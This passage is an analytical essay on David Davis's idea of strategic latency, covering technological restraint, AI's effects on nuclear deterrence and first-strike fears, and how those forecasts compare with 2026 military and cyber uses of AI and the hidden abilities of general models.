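Davis drew recommendations from the record of restraint. Countries should hold back from turning new technologies into weapons and be open about their research, because unused potential usually threatens others less than a finished weapon. They should stigmatise some uses, so that a leader would have to deliberately defy international opinion. They should also keep export controls and make the rewards for restraint "tangible, immediate and lasting."

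Ukraine, one of Davis's examples, shows how hard it is to make such a bargain last. It gave up its Soviet warheads in return for assurances that included Russian respect for its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again, on a much larger scale, in 2022. A government considering a similar bargain today would be foolish to ignore those invasions.

Setting an example of restraint has not worked well either. In 2018, Davis and Nacht wrote that the United States had held back on modernising its nuclear arsenal, partly in the hope that others would rely less on theirs, but that there was no evidence this had worked. Davis never promised that his remedies would be enough. In 2011, he already thought restraint was eroding in cyberspace and space, and he did not expect future bargains to stop latent technology from redistributing power unless somebody could enforce them.

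The remedies are also better suited to threats from governments than from individuals. For individuals, Davis recommended tough domestic laws. He and Nacht later supported a proposal by another contributor, Jennifer Snow, that officials get to know hackers, hobbyist engineers and do-it-yourself biologists, who might notice dangerous work first. That seems sensible and cheap, although people planning an attack have a strong reason to avoid such communities.

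There is a more basic tension between Davis's 2011 advice to keep latency latent and the 2018 book, in which he and Nacht wrote that the best defence against foreign latency is "a deep wellspring of homegrown strategic latency" for times of need. In theory, the United States could do both by building up a great deal of potential and leaving it unused, but its rivals would have to trust it not to use that potential.

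The 2018 book shows how they might react. In its first chapter, Celeste Chen, Jacob Andriola and James Giordano describe how China funds neuroscience, recruits foreign researchers and can take over civilian work for military purposes. Davis and Nacht call this dual-use groundwork "the essence of strategic latency" and put the chapter in the section on threats. Later chapters discuss how America's national laboratories, its defence research agency and a government-backed investment firm could put civilian technology to national security use faster. A Chinese analyst could use these chapters to describe the United States in much the same way.

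Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, argue that nuclear latency creates uncertainty about a state's intentions because the technology is ambiguous. The uncertainty should be greater for technologies that have no inspectors and no material to weigh. Openness would reduce it, but a government may not want to reveal capabilities it is counting on in an emergency.

The effect of the "wellspring" depends on what it contains. Good universities, skilled engineers and spare factory capacity are unlikely to frighten anyone much, because turning them into a particular weapon takes years. Because their lead time is short, finished designs and production lines that are ready to switch over would be far more useful in a crisis and would alarm a rival far more.

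## What Davis and his colleagues concluded about artificial intelligence

Davis and his colleagues did their main work on AI in 2018 and 2019, when armed forces had little experience of using it in combat. With no outcomes to measure, they relied on expert opinion and on Cold War reasoning about how a new technology might upset nuclear deterrence. A summary of one of their workshops, *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie, 2018), acknowledged that "direct evidence is in short supply."

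In the closing chapter of their 2018 book, Davis and Nacht reported that their contributors disagreed about whether AI was a strategic game changer. Some ranked it near the top of the "all-time greatest hits of strategic latency". Others doubted that anyone had data reliable enough for AI to predict events or run military operations. By Pilat's nuclear standard, AI would not qualify as a game changer. The contributors also disagreed about whether big data and the internet of things were revolutionary or merely incremental. This surprised the editors, because Russian election meddling and a wave of hacking had taken place during the project.

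They did agree about convergence, the idea that AI combined with other technologies could produce new military capabilities. One example was a swarm of self-directing vehicles carrying unconventional weapons, though even that might not match the destructive power of an atomic bomb. This was easy to agree on because people could accept it whether they thought AI was revolutionary or incremental. But analysts can still put the idea to practical use by watching what armed forces connect AI to.

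### An enabling technology

In September 2018, the Livermore centre and the nongovernmental organisation Technology for Global Security brought together officials, scholars, engineers and company representatives for a workshop. According to *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018), the workshop's question was whether the practice of nuclear deterrence would need rethinking by the end of the next decade. Some participants said that an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought people were exaggerating, because the data was unreliable, each algorithm worked only on a narrow range of problems, and nobody could see how a neural network had reached its answer.

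In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, Davis (2019) drew on the workshop to set an agenda rather than settle anything. He described most AI as pattern-recognition software, very good at finding needles in haystacks "as long as you know what you are looking for." He called it an enabling technology, meaning it improves the systems people attach it to. He thought it was well established and not especially disruptive in business and science, but "loaded with latent military potential."

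Davis divided the military uses of artificial intelligence into battlefield uses, which help forces win engagements, and strategic uses, which could affect leaders' decisions about starting, widening or ending a war. Battlefield uses include war games, drone navigation, and sorting intelligence, as in a Livermore project that searches images, text and video for signs of nuclear proliferation. Strategic uses include missile defence, cyberattacks on command networks, and finding and striking an enemy's most important weapons.

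The boundary between strategic and battlefield uses was not very firm. In March 2019, Davis discussed Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance data, under the strategic heading. Later that year, he revised *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* for *PRISM*, a National Defense University journal, and moved Maven to the battlefield heading. In the revised version, he also defined "strategic" as "extraordinarily consequential actions capable of causing a shift in the balance of power." He acknowledged that battlefield actions could have strategic effects, so the division is better suited to classifying how people use a system than the system itself.

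### How better sensing could unsettle deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Mobile missiles help because an attacker can't destroy what it can't find. Davis's main worry was that AI might find them. In his account:

1. AI combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors quickly enough to locate mobile missiles.
2. Precise weapons destroy most of them.
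3. Missile defences, which AI has also improved, shoot down the few that the victim manages to launch.
4. A rival that sees these capabilities coming fears a disarming first strike and takes countermeasures.

This is an example of convergence, because sensing, accurate weapons and defences are each much less threatening alone than together. Gasser and colleagues recorded an early version, in which the attacker might not need to use its own nuclear weapons.

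An example with invented numbers illustrates how demanding the attack would be. Suppose a country has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each. The attacker destroys 95 of them, and its defences have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each of the other five. The chance of stopping all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent risk that at least one nuclear warhead gets through. If the country doubles its missiles and the attacker still destroys 95 per cent, ten survive and the risk rises to 65 per cent.

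Few leaders would accept those odds. Davis made the same point without the arithmetic, and added that better odds of a successful strike would not settle what happens afterwards. He also thought the necessary systems were years away, because different agencies and contractors had built American sensors and weapons separately and nobody could connect them all. His best evidence for the first step was a Defense Science Board study of how to find missile batteries deployed to keep American forces out of a region. Finding nuclear missiles spread across the interior of Russia or China is much harder.

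But the mechanism doesn't require anyone to attack. In the example, the country with 100 missiles can expect an average of half a warhead to get through, and it can't know what risk its enemy would take in a crisis. Davis recalled that before Pearl Harbor the United States knew Japan could launch a raid across the Pacific but misjudged its willingness to take the risk. A worried government might hide or harden its missiles, which is fairly harmless. It might also adopt launch on warning, firing when its sensors report an attack, before any warheads land. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

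Workshop participants thought that leaders were very unlikely to knowingly give a machine launch authority. This is only partly reassuring, because a leader with a few minutes to act on a computer's warning keeps formal authority but has little chance to check it for errors.

Davis's example of a countermeasure was Vladimir Putin's announcement in March 2018 of new weapons that Putin said no missile defence could stop. The example shows that fear for retaliatory forces can drive an arms build-up, but it is weak evidence about AI, because Putin blamed the American withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, well before anyone was talking about AI-guided first strikes.

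How much a government worries about better sensing should also depend on how it bases its weapons. A government with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after losing every mobile launcher, while a small arsenal on land is much more vulnerable. The same improvement in sensing could therefore alarm North Korea but not the United States. Davis mostly discussed the great powers, where the mechanism he described is weakest.

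### Four conclusions about deterrence

Davis concluded that AI could raise the perceived risk of surprise attack but had not changed the basic logic of deterrence. He expected its effects in Europe and Asia to be mixed. He thought that within five to ten years AI would help US and allied forces overcome the Russian and Chinese systems meant to keep them at a distance, which would strengthen conventional deterrence and reassure the allies. But he thought this advantage could also backfire, because Russia or China might use nuclear weapons to escape a humiliating defeat.

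Third, he thought competition in military AI could be stabilising, because no country would keep its lead for long and rivals with similar capabilities would preserve a balance of power. This argument works for some capabilities, such as defending territory, but not for the one that worried him most, the ability to destroy an opponent's missiles. If two countries both have that ability, each has a reason to shoot first, so their equality makes a crisis worse.

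Fourth, he expected uncertainty about AI to have unintended consequences, and he listed eight ways this could happen. In four of them, AI gets something wrong because of corrupted data, its own errors, unpredictable interactions with other AI systems, or unexpected combinations with technologies such as quantum computing, usually leading to a strike on the wrong target. In another two, people could use AI to spread fake news and faked video that push leaders towards escalation, or to attack a nuclear command network, leaving its owner feeling that it must use its weapons or lose them.

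The remaining two could happen even if AI worked perfectly. If it could track submarines, the safest retaliatory forces would become vulnerable. And if it made war fast enough, diplomats would have no time to stop it. Davis gave the example of General Curtis LeMay, who told President Kennedy three days into the Cuban missile crisis that he saw no solution except direct military action. Ten days later, the two sides settled the crisis by diplomacy. A machine that had helped Kennedy act sooner might have done great harm.

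Davis did not estimate how likely any of these possibilities was. In March 2019, he wrote that AI's rate of error "is untenable" for decisions affecting strategic stability. He later softened this slightly in the *PRISM* version, writing that it "could be untenable."

Field tests could settle some of the questions about battlefield uses. Blanken and Swintek (2021) proposed in *Special Operations Forces as a Rapid Prototyping Laboratory*, a chapter of the 2021 latency book, that special operations units try out new technology against real opponents. If American forces were working in two similar Afghan provinces, for example, they could introduce an innovation in one and compare the results. The chapter mentions AI only briefly, as a way of learning from the feedback. Field tests would be a clear improvement on workshop opinion, but they cannot be used to study a disarming nuclear strike.

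Blanken and Swintek also wrote that basic technologies were developing outside the Pentagon's control "for the first time in American history." This is a fair description of AI, and Davis had also warned that governments would depend on private companies for it. But it was not the first time, since Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers did their work before the Pentagon existed.

### How the forecasts have held up

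By 2026, that dependence was plain. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described American plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified military networks. (Giordano had also contributed to the 2018 latency book.)

Maven had grown from a project to help find Islamic State fighters into a targeting system run on Palantir's software. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Davis had warned that a 90 per cent success rate could mislead commanders. Nobody has published Maven's actual rate, but at 90 per cent, 1,000 strikes would include 100 mistakes.

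One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cited press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

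If the officials are right, the strike closely resembles what Davis feared about speed and faulty data. But old intelligence can cause deadly mistakes without AI, as it did in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. AI may have made such an error more likely in this strike by leaving people less time to check each target, but only a proper account of how they chose the target could show whether it did. The war also provides no direct evidence about the first-strike mechanism, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

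Davis expected AI to strengthen cyberattack and cyber defence equally. Good evidence now supports his forecast about attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically did it for $168. In April, the institute had only just seen a model beat its small, weakly defended test network.

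The test can't show whether attack has gained more than defence, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A company could run the same model on its own network and repair the flaws it finds. But repairs take time, and many hospitals and water companies run old software that they can't easily replace. Even if AI helps both sides equally in principle, attackers benefit whenever they can act on a discovery faster than defenders can, which is the lead-time condition with a lead of perhaps hours.

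He was also only partly right that AI is "freely available to everyone." Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained file for download. But the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reported that Amazon's open model Ergo cost a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but completed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Opus.

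Companies also hold some models back. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a leading index while only selected users had access to it, according to Artificial Analysis in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). So diffusion is fast but not instant, and defenders may have a model for a few months before most attackers do. Training a leading model also takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, which are easier for outsiders to count than software. Governments therefore have some control over who trains the best models, but they can't control a model file that people have already downloaded.

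In 2019, Davis wrote that AI was "a long way" from replicating human-like reasoning in general, and he said most experts seemed to agree. That judgement is now out of date. General-purpose models prove famous theorems, carry out long software projects and do original security research. They can also find useful information that nobody told them to look for. Davis based his whole analysis on narrow tools that improve existing weapons, so he had little to say about a single model that can do many kinds of skilled work.

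### What latency adds to "dual-use"

In 2011, Davis defined a latent technology as one whose advantage remains untapped. Armed forces have tapped much of AI's advantage, and the term "dual-use" already describes models that serve both offices and armies, so it is fair to ask what "latency" adds.

The best reply is that general models may have abilities that nobody, including their developers, has found. Developers train a general model on a vast range of material and find out what it can do by testing it afterwards, whereas engineers who design a missile know roughly what it will do. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general models could design new proteins, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs based on GPT-6.2's work bound to five different targets, although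 specialised models helped to supply and choose the designs. GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the models that broke into the institute's network.

If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model that is already in wide use, the lead time could be very short. They might need only better instructions and the right software tools, and would not need a factory, a new laboratory or an unusual purchase. Outsiders would see no change in the model. The term "dual-use" does not convey this, because it describes the uses people know about.

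This kind of latency differs considerably from the kind Davis started with. Japan's government knows it has plutonium and can decide not to make weapons from it, but nobody can decide against using an ability they haven't discovered. Treaties, norms and the study of intentions therefore can't help until somebody discovers it. The 2014 definition, which includes the phrase "inherent potential", fits this case better than the 2011 one.

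The claim that a model has hidden abilities is also hard to disprove. If testers don't find an ability, the model may lack it, or they may not have found the right way to bring it out. Still, repeated failure by skilled testers with plenty of time and money should count as some evidence that the ability is absent, and success proves that it exists. But a government that finds a dangerous ability also learns how to use it, so a rival could reasonably mistake its safety testing for weapons research.
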